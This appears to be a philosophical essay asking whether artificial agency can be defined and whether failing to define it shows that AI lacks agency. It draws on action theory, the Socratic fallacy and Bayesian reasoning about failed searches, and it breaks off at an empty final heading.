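# Can artificial agency be defined, and does failure to define it show that AI lacks agency?

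## What does it mean to ask whether an AI system is an agent?

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. Agency is the capacity to act, and artificial agency is that capacity in a built system such as a computer program or a robot. People disagree about whether any built system has it, and those who think so rarely argue for it. In their classic textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define AI as the study of agents that receive percepts (inputs from their surroundings) and perform actions. The philosopher Hong Yu Wong objects in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that they assume artificial systems are agents and never defend that assumption. On Wong's reading, much of the research literature has the same gap, offering ethical and practical reasons for treating programs as agents but no discussion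 of how a program could be one.

Sceptics answer that all this is a manner of speaking. People say that a volcano destroyed a village, that a scarecrow frightens off birds and that detergent cleans stains, without implying that these things are agents in the way bees or people are. In the sceptics' view, "the AI did it" likewise only identifies a cause of what happened.

Wong is puzzled that AI researchers are much more guarded about whether their systems have real intelligence or understanding than about whether they are agents. The reason may be an accident of history. In 1980 John Searle published his Chinese Room argument, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer could handle symbols correctly without understanding them, and its fame made researchers careful about using the word "understanding". They never became as careful with "agent", although the two issues look rather alike.

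### Acting and being acted on

In a very broad sense of the word, anything that causes a change in something else is an agent, so agents are virtually everywhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. A volcano is an agent in this sense, and so is every program that has ever run. Sceptics about AI agency have no reason to deny this, so there is no dispute about whether AI systems are agents in this sense.

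The contested sense of agency is narrower, and it comes in grades. A fire is active and the log it burns is passive, but ants that build a nest, or a cat that stalks a bird, act in a sense in which the fire does not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. A tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle also sets apart the things that human beings do intentionally, such as making a phone call or knitting a sweater. So a computer program could be grouped in at least three ways: with the fire, with the ants, or with the knitter. The sceptic groups it with the fire. Someone who disagrees can group it with the ants instead of the knitter, and overlooking that option causes a good deal of confusion.

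Philosophers usually approach the distinction between what someone does and what merely happens to them through human examples. I might raise my arm to greet a friend, or my arm might go up because an experimenter has sent a magnetic pulse into my brain. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. Kicking a ball differs in the same way from the jerk of the leg when a doctor taps the knee. The distinction also applies to thinking. A person may work through a problem and reach the solution, or the solution may occur to her while her mind is wandering. In each pair, the result can be the same whether the person brought it about or it merely happened.

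Wong argues that this question combines two problems. The problem of action is to determine when a stretch of a system's behaviour is an exercise of its agency, rather than something that merely happens to it. The problem of agenthood is to determine whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have written almost entirely about the problem of action because their examples were healthy adult humans, whose status as agents nobody seriously doubts. They could therefore go straight to distinguishing someone raising an arm from the arm merely rising. Whether infants are agents is less clear, and the question gets harder for animals the more they differ from us.

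With AI, we have to ask whether a system is an agent before we ask which of its behaviours are actions, because if it cannot act, none of them are. A program may produce an output because of what it learned in training or because of a glitch in a circuit. Wong argues that this contrast does not show the learned output to be active in any substantial way, and this seems right, even if the learned output appears to be more the program's own doing. A clock that strikes twelve because its gears have reached noon differs from one that strikes because someone dropped it, but few people would call the clock an agent for that reason.

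Deciding whether a system is an agent still requires some thought about action. As Wong concedes, one cannot judge whether a system can act without some idea of what its acting would consist in, at least for the central part of its behaviour. The problem of agenthood comes first in the sense that if the system is not an agent, there is no need to go on to the problem of action.

### Two conceptions and a thermostat

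The most influential philosophical account of action comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the standard conception and describes two core claims: intentional action is the basic notion from which all other action derives, and acting intentionally is, at least typically, acting for a reason. Suppose you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it is the same event as something you did intentionally (or, on a rival version, results from it). If you had fainted and fallen against the switch, you would have done neither. On this account, therefore, a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally.

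Anscombe and Davidson disagree about what it is to act for a reason. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the agent can answer the question "Why?" from her own point of view, whether or not she rehearsed the answer beforehand. For Davidson, the agent must have a desire and a belief that make sense of the action and also cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry might also have wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it, yet have gone only for the haircut. Both pairs of desire and belief would make sense of the trip, and Davidson thought the only way to say which pair explains it is to say which one caused it. Later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, gave intentions the central role instead, arguing that a desire for clean teeth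 does not move anyone towards the dentist until she intends to go.

All of these accounts of agency are demanding, meaning that they require reasons, intentions, understanding or life. A minimal account requires none of them. The requirement for reasons is also one of philosophers' main grounds for denying that AI has agency.

The engineering usage is minimal. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig count as an agent whatever one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, that is, through motors, a screen, a network connection or anything else by which it makes a difference. They then describe its behaviour by a function. If P is the set of possible percepts and A the set of available actions, the agent function is

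f : P* → A

where P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts. In other words, the function assigns an action to every history of inputs that the system could have had. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. That rule fixes the whole (endless) table of histories and actions, and Russell and Norvig hold that such a table tells us more or less everything there is to say about the agent. Beliefs, desires and reasons do not appear in it.

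A thermostat shows how much the two conceptions differ. Its percept is the room's temperature, and its two actions are turning the heater on below 19 degrees and turning it off otherwise. This rule is a simple agent function, so the thermostat is an agent in the engineering sense. Textbook writers readily accept this. *Agent Design Space*, a section of another AI textbook, describes agents ranging in complexity from thermostats to companies.

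Applied to the thermostat, Anscombe's question is why it turned the heater on. "To keep the room warm" is a fine answer, but it gives the reason of whoever installed the device. The thermostat has no reason of its own, and it has no desire for warmth or belief about heaters that could have caused it to turn the heater on. On the standard conception, it is therefore not an agent. The two sides can disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent without disagreeing about any engineering fact.

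One might object that the thermostat does have a belief of sorts, namely that the room is too cold. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought it legitimate to talk this way, and Daniel Dennett has a general defence of such talk. On his view, we take the "intentional stance" when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and if the predictions succeed, the attribution is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on Dennett's approach, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, however. They think that a system has beliefs only if it has internal states with the right representational content, and it is far from obvious that artificial systems do. So the standard conception's denial that the thermostat is an agent depends on a view about beliefs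 as well as a view about action, and for more complicated machines the answer depends mostly on the view about beliefs.

### What the question is not about

Several other questions often come up alongside this one. Intelligence, in the sense of understanding and reasoning, is a separate matter at the outset, since Russell and Norvig can ask whether an agent is intelligent or stupid. Anyone who thinks agency requires understanding needs to argue for it. Consciousness is separate too, since even defenders of the standard theory don't require conscious deliberation before every action, and a practised driver's habitual movements count. Moral responsibility requires more than agency, because a cat that stalks a bird acts, but nobody blames it. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, as an attorney does for a client. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and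 Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats this relationship as a useful model for AI, but it is not what philosophers mean by "agent".

### What a definition can be

People can want quite different things when they ask for a definition of agency, and a definition that is good for one purpose may be useless for another.

A definition in the strictest sense gives necessary and sufficient conditions, usually stated with the phrase "if and only if". A condition is necessary if nothing counts as an agent without meeting it, and sufficient if everything that meets it counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal theory of action this form: a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states cause it. One clear counterexample is enough to refute such a definition, and Davidson himself gave one. A climber holding another man on a rope wants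 to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the man falls. A desire and a belief caused the movement, as the definition requires, but the climber did not let go intentionally, and he did not really do anything. So the conditions are not sufficient.

Philosophers have tried to repair the formula. Some require that an intention directly cause the movement. Others require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was really letting go would have opened his hands differently if the rope had been sticky, but this climber would not have. Harry Frankfurt requires that the mechanism guide the movement while it is happening. Davidson doubted that any such analysis would succeed. The conditions face another objection if they are meant to cover all agency. If ants act without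 having beliefs or desires, then beliefs and desires are not necessary for agency.

A stipulation only announces how a writer will use a word for some purpose, so the only sensible complaint is that the usage does not serve that purpose. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides everything into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving the percept "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the textbook whose examples of agents range from thermostats to companies, similarly treats the claim that an agent has goals as a modelling assumption, apt for a drug-sniffing dog in some applications and perhaps not in others.

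Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write for a particular purpose, the governance of AI. To work out which systems need what kind of oversight, they pick out those that can pursue goals across several domains with limited external control, and grade them by autonomy, efficacy, generality and the complexity of their goals. They do not require human-like mental states. They point out that a robot can find its way around a room and do complicated things there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. This is a sensible place for a regulator to draw the line, whether or not Anscombe would have counted the robot as an agent.

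This partly answers Wong's complaint about the undefended premise, since a stipulation needs no defence. But a stipulation also proves nothing outside its own purpose, so a sceptic can accept Russell and Norvig's whole chapter and still compare AI to volcanoes. Even thermostats are agents in the textbook sense. It would be a mistake to infer that a system is an agent in the sense that separates the ants from the fire just because it meets the textbook definition, since no one has shown that the one implies the other.

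Refinement, which philosophers often call explication, falls between strict definition and stipulation. It makes a vague everyday concept more precise by keeping the cases people are sure about and accepting that some of the others must be settled by decision. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994) take this approach in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*. They start with a dictionary definition of an agent as one who, or that which, exerts power or produces an effect, which would include a volcano. They add that an agent operates without direct intervention by others (one common meaning of "autonomy") and does as well as it can by some measure of performance, but find that a transistor still qualifies. They then consider the suggestion that agents are "high-level" systems that reason explicitly with symbols. This excludes transistors and thermostats, but they reject it because it also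 excludes Rodney Brooks's robots, which did impressive things without explicit reasoning.

Wooldridge and Jennings propose that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires Dennett's intentional stance. This excludes a light switch, even though one can coherently describe it as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. Most adults would find that description absurd, and we don't need it because we know how a switch works and can say so more simply. The proposal has an awkward consequence, which Wooldridge and Jennings partly acknowledge when they observe that the more we know about a system, the less we need the intentional stance to explain it. The same machine might be an agent for its puzzled user and a mechanism for the engineer who built it, unless one first settles how the system is to be described. Luciano Floridi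 and J. W. Sanders require this by tying agency to a stated level of abstraction, which is a declared set of variables through which someone describes the system.

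## Does the lack of a definition show that AI has no agency?

Floridi and Sanders may not succeed either. No strict definition of agency has won general agreement so far, and someone might take this record as a reason to deny that AI systems act at all. Written out, the argument would be:

1. Nobody has a convincing definition of artificial agency.
2. If nobody has a convincing definition of something, it does not exist.
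3. So artificial agency does not exist.

We can call this the blunt argument. Its first premise is roughly true if "convincing" means convincing to most people who have thought about the matter. The second is very hard to believe, and no philosopher in this debate seems to hold it. The closest is van Lier's (2023) claim, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, that we must properly understand what an agent is before we can say which artificial systems are agents. But she does not infer that none are, and she thinks engineers may soon build some.

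Three more careful arguments start from a similar observation. They have different conclusions, so it is worth keeping them apart.

One argument is that machines cannot act because nobody has explained how they could. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, comes closest to this. She takes agency to be the capacity for intentional action, which she thinks requires mental states. She examines two theories of what it is to have mental states, finds that neither provides "a convincing case" for existing AI systems, and concludes that these systems are not agents. But her argument does not rest only on the lack of an explanation, since she names a condition for agency and gives evidence that existing systems fail to meet it. She also allows that future systems could be agents.

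Another argument is that if nobody has defined "agency" as applied to machines, the sentence "this chatbot is an agent" may have no definite meaning and be neither true nor false. Semler warns of something like this when she writes that the question whether a thing is a moral agent "risks becoming a mere stipulation", because the answer depends on which definition one adopts. She thinks a good theory can avoid this danger, so she doesn't endorse the argument either.

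The last argument is that the burden of proof falls on whoever asserts that AI systems are agents. They must give an account of that agency, and because nobody has given a convincing one, we should not accept the assertion yet. Semler does hold a principle of this kind, writing that the burden "lies heavily" on anyone who claims that a language model has a particular capacity.

### The argument from ignorance and the Socratic fallacy

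The argument that AI has no agency because no one has defined artificial agency is an argument from ignorance, since it treats the lack of a proof as a disproof. It is a strange one, because even a definition would not prove that AI has agency. We can define things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Things that are notoriously hard to define, such as games, can also exist.

A defender of the argument could instead make the weaker claim that we cannot know that any AI system is an agent without a definition. In a 1966 paper on Plato's *Euthyphro*, Peter Geach criticised Socrates for holding the general form of this view and called it the "Socratic fallacy". In *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Wolfsdorf (2020) quotes the two propositions that Geach attributed to Socrates. The first is that if you know that you are correctly calling something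 T, you must be able to give a general criterion for being T. The second is that it is no use trying to arrive at the meaning of "T" by giving examples of things that are T.

Burnyeat, in *Explorations in Ancient and Modern Philosophy Volume 2*, explains why anyone who accepts the demand for a criterion must also give up on examples. To build a definition from examples, you have to know that at least some of them are genuine, and you can't know that until you have the definition. Socrates faces this problem in Plato's *Hippias Major*. After he praises some parts of speeches as beautiful, someone asks how he can know which things are beautiful if he can't say what the beautiful is, and he goes home angry with himself.

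Geach replied that we "know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use to express them. This is surely true of agency. Most people can tell that a cat stalking a bird is doing something and that a burning log is not, but very few could define the difference. Philosophers rely on this ability whenever they test a definition. Davidson's nervous climber was a counterexample to the causal definition of intentional action because readers could see that he had not let go of the rope intentionally. If we needed the correct definition to judge such cases, we could not use them to show that a definition is wrong.

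Some philosophers deny that Socrates made a mistake. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) defends the principle as an innocent consequence of Plato's theory of knowledge. Burnyeat offers a partial defence too. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates claims that someone who does not know what knowledge is does not understand the word "cobbling". This looks absurd, since he has just explained that cobbling is knowledge of how to make shoes. Burnyeat suggests that Socrates means a deeper, philosophical understanding, which only a satisfactory definition provides. People without such a definition still have beliefs about examples, which may well be true but do not amount to knowledge.

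One can set the standard for knowledge that high, but doing so does not support the claim that AI lacks agency, because a belief can fall short of the standard and still be true. Cats, for example, may act even if we don't know, in this demanding sense, that they do.

The sceptic would do better to rely on a weaker principle, that we need a definition only for borderline or controversial cases. Wolfsdorf describes this as a possible reading of Socrates. In the *Laches*, everyone grants that a soldier who keeps his place in the line and does not flee is courageous. It is much less obvious whether Euthyphro's father did something unholy in a peculiar case of homicide, so there one would want to know what holiness is. Wolfsdorf thinks Plato meant the stronger principle, but the weaker one is far more plausible in its own right. It also seems to apply well to AI, because we can know that a cat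 acts without having a definition of agency, while people's judgements about chatbots diverge.

Even this principle leads only to the conclusion that we cannot know whether the chatbot is an agent. It follows just as well that we cannot know that it isn't one. And the principle is not quite true as it stands, because partial knowledge settles many cases. Someone who cannot define "mammal" can still know that a spider is not a mammal, provided he knows that mammals have backbones and spiders do not. In the same way, someone who knows one thing that agency requires, and knows that chatbots lack it, can deny that they are agents without a definition. (Denials of that kind stand or fall with the condition they name, and the missing definition plays no part in them.)

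A sceptic who follows Socrates strictly, and so insists on a definition before anyone may say that AI acts, must also give up saying that it doesn't. On Wolfsdorf's reading, Socrates held that if you don't know what virtue is, you cannot know whether it has some further property, such as being teachable. In the same way, he says, someone who has no idea who Meno is cannot know whether Meno is handsome or rich. Likewise, a person who does not know what agency is cannot know that it requires understanding, or that machines are incapable of it.

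### Human agency, life and vital force

Philosophers have no agreed definition of human agency either, and Wong describes some of the rival theories. Followers of Anscombe tie agency to the ability to give reasons, which makes humans the only genuine agents. Tyler Burge counts even certain single-celled organisms as agents, as long as their behaviour comes from the central capacities of the whole organism and not just from one of its parts. Others tie agency to life, and hold that a system has its own goals only if those goals help keep it alive. These theories conflict over nearly all other animals, but they agree that healthy adult humans are agents, which few people besides Nietzsche have questioned.

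The lack of a definition does not show that AI has no agency, because the same argument would show that people have none. Similarly, psychologists disagree about what intelligence is, but they do not conclude that nobody is intelligent.

The sceptic can answer that human beings are different because they are the examples from which everyone learned what acting is. We do not need a definition to include them, since any definition that left them out would be wrong. Machines were not among those examples. I think this answer is correct, so the comparison with humans gives us no reason to think that AI systems are agents. But the sceptic's argument now relies on a difference between people and machines rather than on the missing definition, which is common to both cases.

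Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life, and viruses are hard to classify under many of the proposed definitions, but nobody takes this to show that trees are not alive. Many scientists also used to believe in a vital force, a special power that only living things were supposed to have. The vital force had no agreed definition either, but later scientists abandoned it because chemists and physiologists gradually explained digestion, respiration and eventually heredity without it, until there was nothing left for it to explain.

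So a sceptic who rejects artificial agency should try to show that it is like vital force, by explaining what AI systems do without needing to appeal to agency. Semler argues this way. She points out that people in ancient civilisations often explained winds and volcanoes by the intentions of gods, and that this stopped making sense once people understood the weather and the earth better. She thinks we can likewise explain a chatbot's outputs better by its predicting the next word than by any beliefs or desires.

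This is a respectable way to argue, but a more detailed explanation does not always replace a less detailed one. Semler herself cites a warning from Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner about what they call the redescription fallacy. It would be silly to say that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings, since the hammers and strings are how it produces harmony. Similarly, chemists explained how organisms live without showing that organisms are not alive. A complete account of next-word prediction would not by itself settle whether a chatbot has agency, because it could explain either why the chatbot has none or how it acts.

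### Explaining how a machine could act

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained, in 1971, how it relieves pain. It would have been an obvious mistake in 1950 to conclude from the lack of an explanation that aspirin could not relieve pain.

A sceptic about AI will object that patients felt better after taking aspirin, so there was clearly something to explain, whereas with machines that is still in dispute. The objection is fair, but it again shifts the argument from the explanation, which was missing in both cases, to the evidence that the phenomenon occurs at all.

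The fact that nobody knows how a machine could act does not show that no machine could, unless we also have a reason to think that there is no explanation to be found. Wong makes this point about a system's architecture, the way its internal parts are organised. Researchers have based their ideas of agency mostly on humans and other animals with a central nervous system, and a machine may be organised quite differently, but this difference alone does not rule out machine agency. To rule it out, we would need a priori reasons, which do not depend on which agents we happen to have met, for thinking that such an organisation could never support agency. Wong also argues that although we can easily imagine an AI system that acts, this does not give us an idea of how it could.

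Semler's argument is harder to assess because she relies on two theories of mind, and her inference works better on one than on the other. On Dennett's theory, as she reads it, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if it is useful to attribute them to it. So if it isn't useful to attribute them to a chatbot, the chatbot has none, whatever is going on inside it. But someone might still find a useful explanation that does attribute them and that Semler has overlooked.

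Semler's other theory, representationalism, is realist, and the internal states it requires could be present without anyone having detected them. Semler finds that, on this theory, studies of models from 2023 and 2024 do not support attributing mental states to AI systems. We therefore should not attribute mental states to the systems on that evidence, but we can conclude that they lack them only if the studies would probably have revealed such states if they were present.

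### Is the claim meaningless?

A word can have a meaning without anyone having defined it. Children use the word "dog" correctly years before they can define it, and most adults never define it. So the mere lack of a definition does not make "this chatbot is an agent" meaningless.

Geach did think, however, that a discussion becomes pointless if two people agree neither on any clear examples of T nor on a criterion for being T, because they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by "T". Some arguments about AI are rather like this. An engineer and a follower of Anscombe may argue for a long time about whether the thermostat is an agent before they notice that they are using "agent" in different senses.

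But most people who argue about AI agency agree on some examples, such as that someone who raises an arm to greet a friend is acting and a stone rolling down a hill is not. Burnyeat thinks this is enough for a discussion, and that the examples and the criterion can both be open to question at once. In the *Laches*, Nicias defines courage as knowledge of what to fear and what to dare. When told that this rules out animals that everybody calls courageous, he denies that they are courageous and calls them bold. The discussion can continue because Nicias still accepts other examples against which Socrates can test the definition. A philosopher who ties agency to reasons can similarly deny that cats act. Her denial may be implausible, but we can understand it.

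Van Lier makes progress on the question of AI agency with only a provisional idea of what an agent is. She starts from the rough thought that an agent is something that things can be "up to", and applies it to self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments and has a robotic platform carry them out. Such a laboratory works independently in one way, but the range of possible experiments is narrow and there is often a fixed way of designing them, so one might prefer to call it highly automated. Van Lier does not decide between these descriptions, but she makes it much clearer what one would have to decide, which would be impossible if the question were meaningless.

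Someone who thinks the claim "this chatbot is an agent" is meaningless cannot deny it, because "this chatbot is not an agent" would then be meaningless too.

### When a failed search is evidence

Failing to find something can still be a reason to think it isn't there. If someone looks for a bottle of milk in a small fridge and doesn't see one, there is probably no milk, because she would almost certainly have seen it if it were there. She would learn very little from failing to see a lost contact lens on a beach, since it would be easy to miss.

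Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let A be the hypothesis that a certain AI system has agency, and let F be the fact that researchers have looked for a convincing account of its agency and failed to find one. Then

P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / [P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)]

Here P(A) is the probability one gave to agency before the search, and P(A | F) is the probability one should give it afterwards. For illustration, suppose that one starts at 50% and that the search fails with probability 0.95 if the system has no agency. That figure is below 1 because people sometimes find a mistaken account convincing.

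If agency is so hard to account for that the search would fail with probability 0.8 even when the system has it, the probability that the system has agency, given the failure, is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 46%. This is only slightly below the initial 50%. If the search is a good one, and would fail with probability only 0.2 when the system has agency, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 17%. In that case, the failure is a serious reason to doubt that the system is an agent, though not proof.

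Philosophers have failed many times to define agency, but their failures are unlikely to be independent. Philosophers who study the same cases of healthy adult humans and share many of the same assumptions will tend to miss the same things. Ten failures of the uninformative sort would lower the probability from 50% to about 15% if each were independent of the others, but without that independence they may provide little more evidence than one.

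The calculation also shows what is wrong with the blunt argument. Its premise is that no definition has been found, but looking for a general definition of agency doesn't involve looking for anything inside a particular machine. Philosophers would probably have failed to agree on one whether or not some chatbot was an agent. If the failure is equally likely either way, say with probability 0.9, the formula returns the initial 50%. If artificial agents exist, they arguably make a general definition slightly harder to find, since it has to cover more varied things.

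### Looking inside the machine

A more promising search would examine a particular system, and Wong argues that we have to conduct one. He says we cannot rely on behaviour alone, because people attribute agency far too easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people attribute it even to flat geometric figures that appear to move. We can guard against this by setting stricter conditions. Dennett, for instance, requires the intentional stance to pick out real patterns in the system's behaviour that we would otherwise miss. But Wong thinks a deeper problem remains. If a system met all the behavioural conditions, and we then discovered that nothing in its architecture could plausibly be a basis for agency, he says we would surely withdraw the attribution.

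In 1770, for example, Wolfgang von Kempelen built a chess-playing machine, later known as the Mechanical Turk. It beat many human opponents and behaved just as a strong player would, because a strong player was hiding in the cabinet. Once people learned this, they had no reason to go on saying that the machine was playing chess.

Dennett would probably resist Wong's argument, since he does not require an agent to have any particular architecture. It is also unclear whether every odd discovery about something's insides would lead us to stop calling it an agent. Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people, and whose insides scientists do not yet understand. She asks, in connection with moral agency, whether it would matter if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms, or to be a control room full of shrunken humans. The shrunken humans would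 be like the man in Kempelen's cabinet, because they, not TJ, would be making the decisions. The gummy worms seem different. If they were somehow organised to produce TJ's conversation, many people would conclude that gummy worms can do more than they had thought.

Even if Wong is right that agency needs some basis in a system's architecture, his argument supports denying that a system has agency only if we discover that it has no such basis. If we have merely not found one, we should suspend judgement, unless our search was good enough that it would have found a basis if there were one.

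We can search a thermostat for agency very thoroughly, because an engineer can explain everything that happens inside it. If agency required beliefs, it would be hard to see what in a thermostat could count as one. Large language models are harder to search. Wong observes that we understand how engineers train these models but do not quite understand how the training produces their capacities. Theorists also disagree about what to look for. Wong does find one possible basis for agency in ChatGPT, which is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system comes to favour the outputs that earn it the most reward. This might mean that the system has goals in some sense. He counted the poor scores of the models of the time on tests of abstract reasoning as evidence against this, but later models have made that evidence outdated.

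So for large models, the chance of failing to detect agency that is present seems closer to 0.8 than to 0.2. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it could change as researchers understand these systems' inner workings better. Wong does not deny that AI systems are agents. He asks people who believe they are to take seriously the challenge of demonstrating it, and warns everyone else that artificial agency may look very different from the kinds we know.

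### The burden of proof and the opposite mistake

Even if whoever asserts agency has to prove it, a failure to prove it does not show that AI has no agency. The burden of proof determines only who has to argue and what to assume in the meantime. Similarly, a jury can acquit a defendant because the prosecution's case was too weak without establishing that he is innocent.

Semler's reasons for placing the burden where she does are mostly reasons for caution about thin evidence. She discusses an experiment by Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick in which GPT-4 decided whether unusual objects counted as mops, pencils or whistles, and answered much as people did. She objects that three kinds of object are too few to show that the model has a general understanding of how things in the world work. She adds that for every study reporting some capacity in language models there is often another reporting the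 opposite, and that these models fail at folk reasoning more often than they succeed. Readers should be slow to draw conclusions from results like these, but the warnings about small samples and conflicting studies apply in both directions. If GPT-4 had done badly, three kinds of object would also have been too few to show that it lacked this understanding.

Another reason to put the burden of proof on the believer is that most things people build, including bridges, scissors and nearly all software, are not agents in any interesting sense. Someone who starts from this observation might give a new system only a 10% chance of having agency. Her estimate would fall to about 9% after the uninformative search and about 2% after the good one. She would be entitled to doubt that the system is an agent in either case. After the uninformative search, though, nearly all of her doubt would come from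 her starting estimate, and she would need a reason for thinking that this system resembles bridges and scissors in the relevant way. The assertion that AI is *not* an agent is also a claim about the world and needs support like any other.

Those who believe in AI agency can make the same mistake in reverse:

1. Nobody has shown that AI systems are not agents.
2. If nobody has shown that something is not an agent, it is one.
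3. So AI systems are agents.

Concluding that AI has agency because nobody can rule it out is also an argument from ignorance. Without an agreed definition of agency, nobody can prove from one that a volcano is not an agent, but that is no reason to think that volcanoes act. Suppose the probability that a system has agency starts at 50%, and that attempts to rule agency out would fail with probability 0.95 if the system had it and 0.8 if it did not. Their failure would then raise the probability of agency only to about 54%. If the attempts were better, and would fail with probability only 0.2 when there was no agency, their failure would raise it to about 83%.

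Even a proof that a machine could be an agent would not show that any machine now in use is one, so people who believe that current AI has agency would need a further argument.

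## Why is there no agreed definition of agency?

In the 1990s, software companies and university laboratories began to call many of their programs agents, and people wanted to know how an agent differed from any other program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions and tested several of them on a payroll program, ordinary software that a useful definition should exclude.

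Some definitions seemed to count a payroll program as an agent. Russell and Norvig's textbook definition covers every program, if one counts whatever supplies the input and receives the output as the program's environment. IBM's definition required an agent to work for a user or another program with "some degree of independence", which might include a payroll program, especially one that started itself on a certain day of the month. Other definitions excluded far too much. One defined agents as programs that hold dialogues and negotiate, which excludes nearly all ordinary software. Another required purposeful action in the real world, which excludes all software, including the programs that most of the other writers had in mind.

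Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition had grown out of its author's favourite examples, and admitted that this was true of their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a part of an environment that senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this definition because its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then waits to be called again. A thermostat and a bacterium both pass, which Franklin and Graesser accepted, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

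Almost thirty years later, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) listed some twenty definitions from research papers, companies and blogs, which disagree just as much. One from 1994 allows agents to be as simple as subroutines, small pieces of a program that other parts call on. Yet researchers at Apple proposed in the same year that agents must be persistent, to distinguish them from subroutines. Salesforce's definition mentions only understanding and answering customers' enquiries without human help. Most of the definitions imply that an agent can take at least one step without input from a user, which is also true of a payroll program.

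Experts disagree even when they discuss the question in person. Facal's *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026) reports on a May 2026 symposium organised by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO, where one panel discussed the minimal conditions for artificial agency. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre named interactivity, adaptability and self-directedness, meaning the pursuit of one's own ends. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, said an agent must be distinct from its environment, be able to influence it, and pursue outcomes that matter to the agent itself. Jeff Sebo doubted that there was a single thing to define. He distinguished minimal agency, which needs only goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds the ability to reflect on and revise these.

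The participants generally agreed that current AI systems pursue goals that people have given them, but they disagreed about how much this matters. Cossette-Lefebvre thought it separates AI agents from agents in the philosopher's sense. Bergerot thought a system with assigned goals could still have limited agency. Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than human beings, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want. The participants also questioned whether human agency is the right standard of comparison, and reached no consensus on whether agency requires a body.

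Even agreement on the conditions for agency might not have settled whether AI has it. On another panel, Xabier Barandiaran named almost the same three conditions as Bergerot and suggested that current AI is intelligence without agency. Their views may differ partly because he was speaking mainly of language models and she of reinforcement learning.

### Unfinished definitions and degrees of agency

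Perhaps the definitions are unfinished. Franklin and Graesser improved on Russell and Norvig's definition for their purposes by requiring a program's output to affect its later input, which excluded the payroll program. More work of this kind might also exclude the thermostat. If so, the question of whether a chatbot is an agent has one correct answer, which nobody will know until someone finds the right conditions.

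People can only improve a definition together if they agree on which cases it gets wrong. Philosophers agreed about Davidson's nervous climber, but they do not agree on whether a thermostat is an agent. One can always add a condition that excludes thermostats, but the result may define something narrower than agency.

Definitions of agency also show little sign of converging. In *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents*, Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic (2009) complain that existing definitions "describe rather than define" agents, but then adopt Russell and Norvig's wording almost unchanged. Their examples of agents include people, the ego of psychoanalysis and the head of a Turing machine (the part that reads and writes symbols in Turing's mathematical model of a computer). They also discuss a classification that includes agents without perception, which the wording they adopted rules out.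 The lack of convergence is not strong evidence that no definition will ever succeed, because the programs people want to classify have changed so much over the same period.

A different explanation is that agency comes in degrees. Franklin and Graesser say that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges, so an exact definition of something in the real world "must fail around the edges". Bergerot and several others at the IVADO symposium also favoured treating agency as a matter of degree. On this view, a chatbot might have more agency than a thermostat and less than a cat, and agency need not begin at any exact point. A plain yes or no to whether an AI system is an agent would then often be misleading.

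But some properties that come in degrees, such as height, are easy to define. People disagree about what a system with more agency has more of. Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how far a model, rather than a person, controls what a program does. Bergerot discussed a measure called empowerment, the amount of control an agent can exert over its environment. A program that writes and runs its own code inside a sealed computer might rank high on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, even though it controls almost nothing outside that computer. A sceptic can also accept that agency comes in degrees and still say that existing AI systems have none.

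### One word for several things

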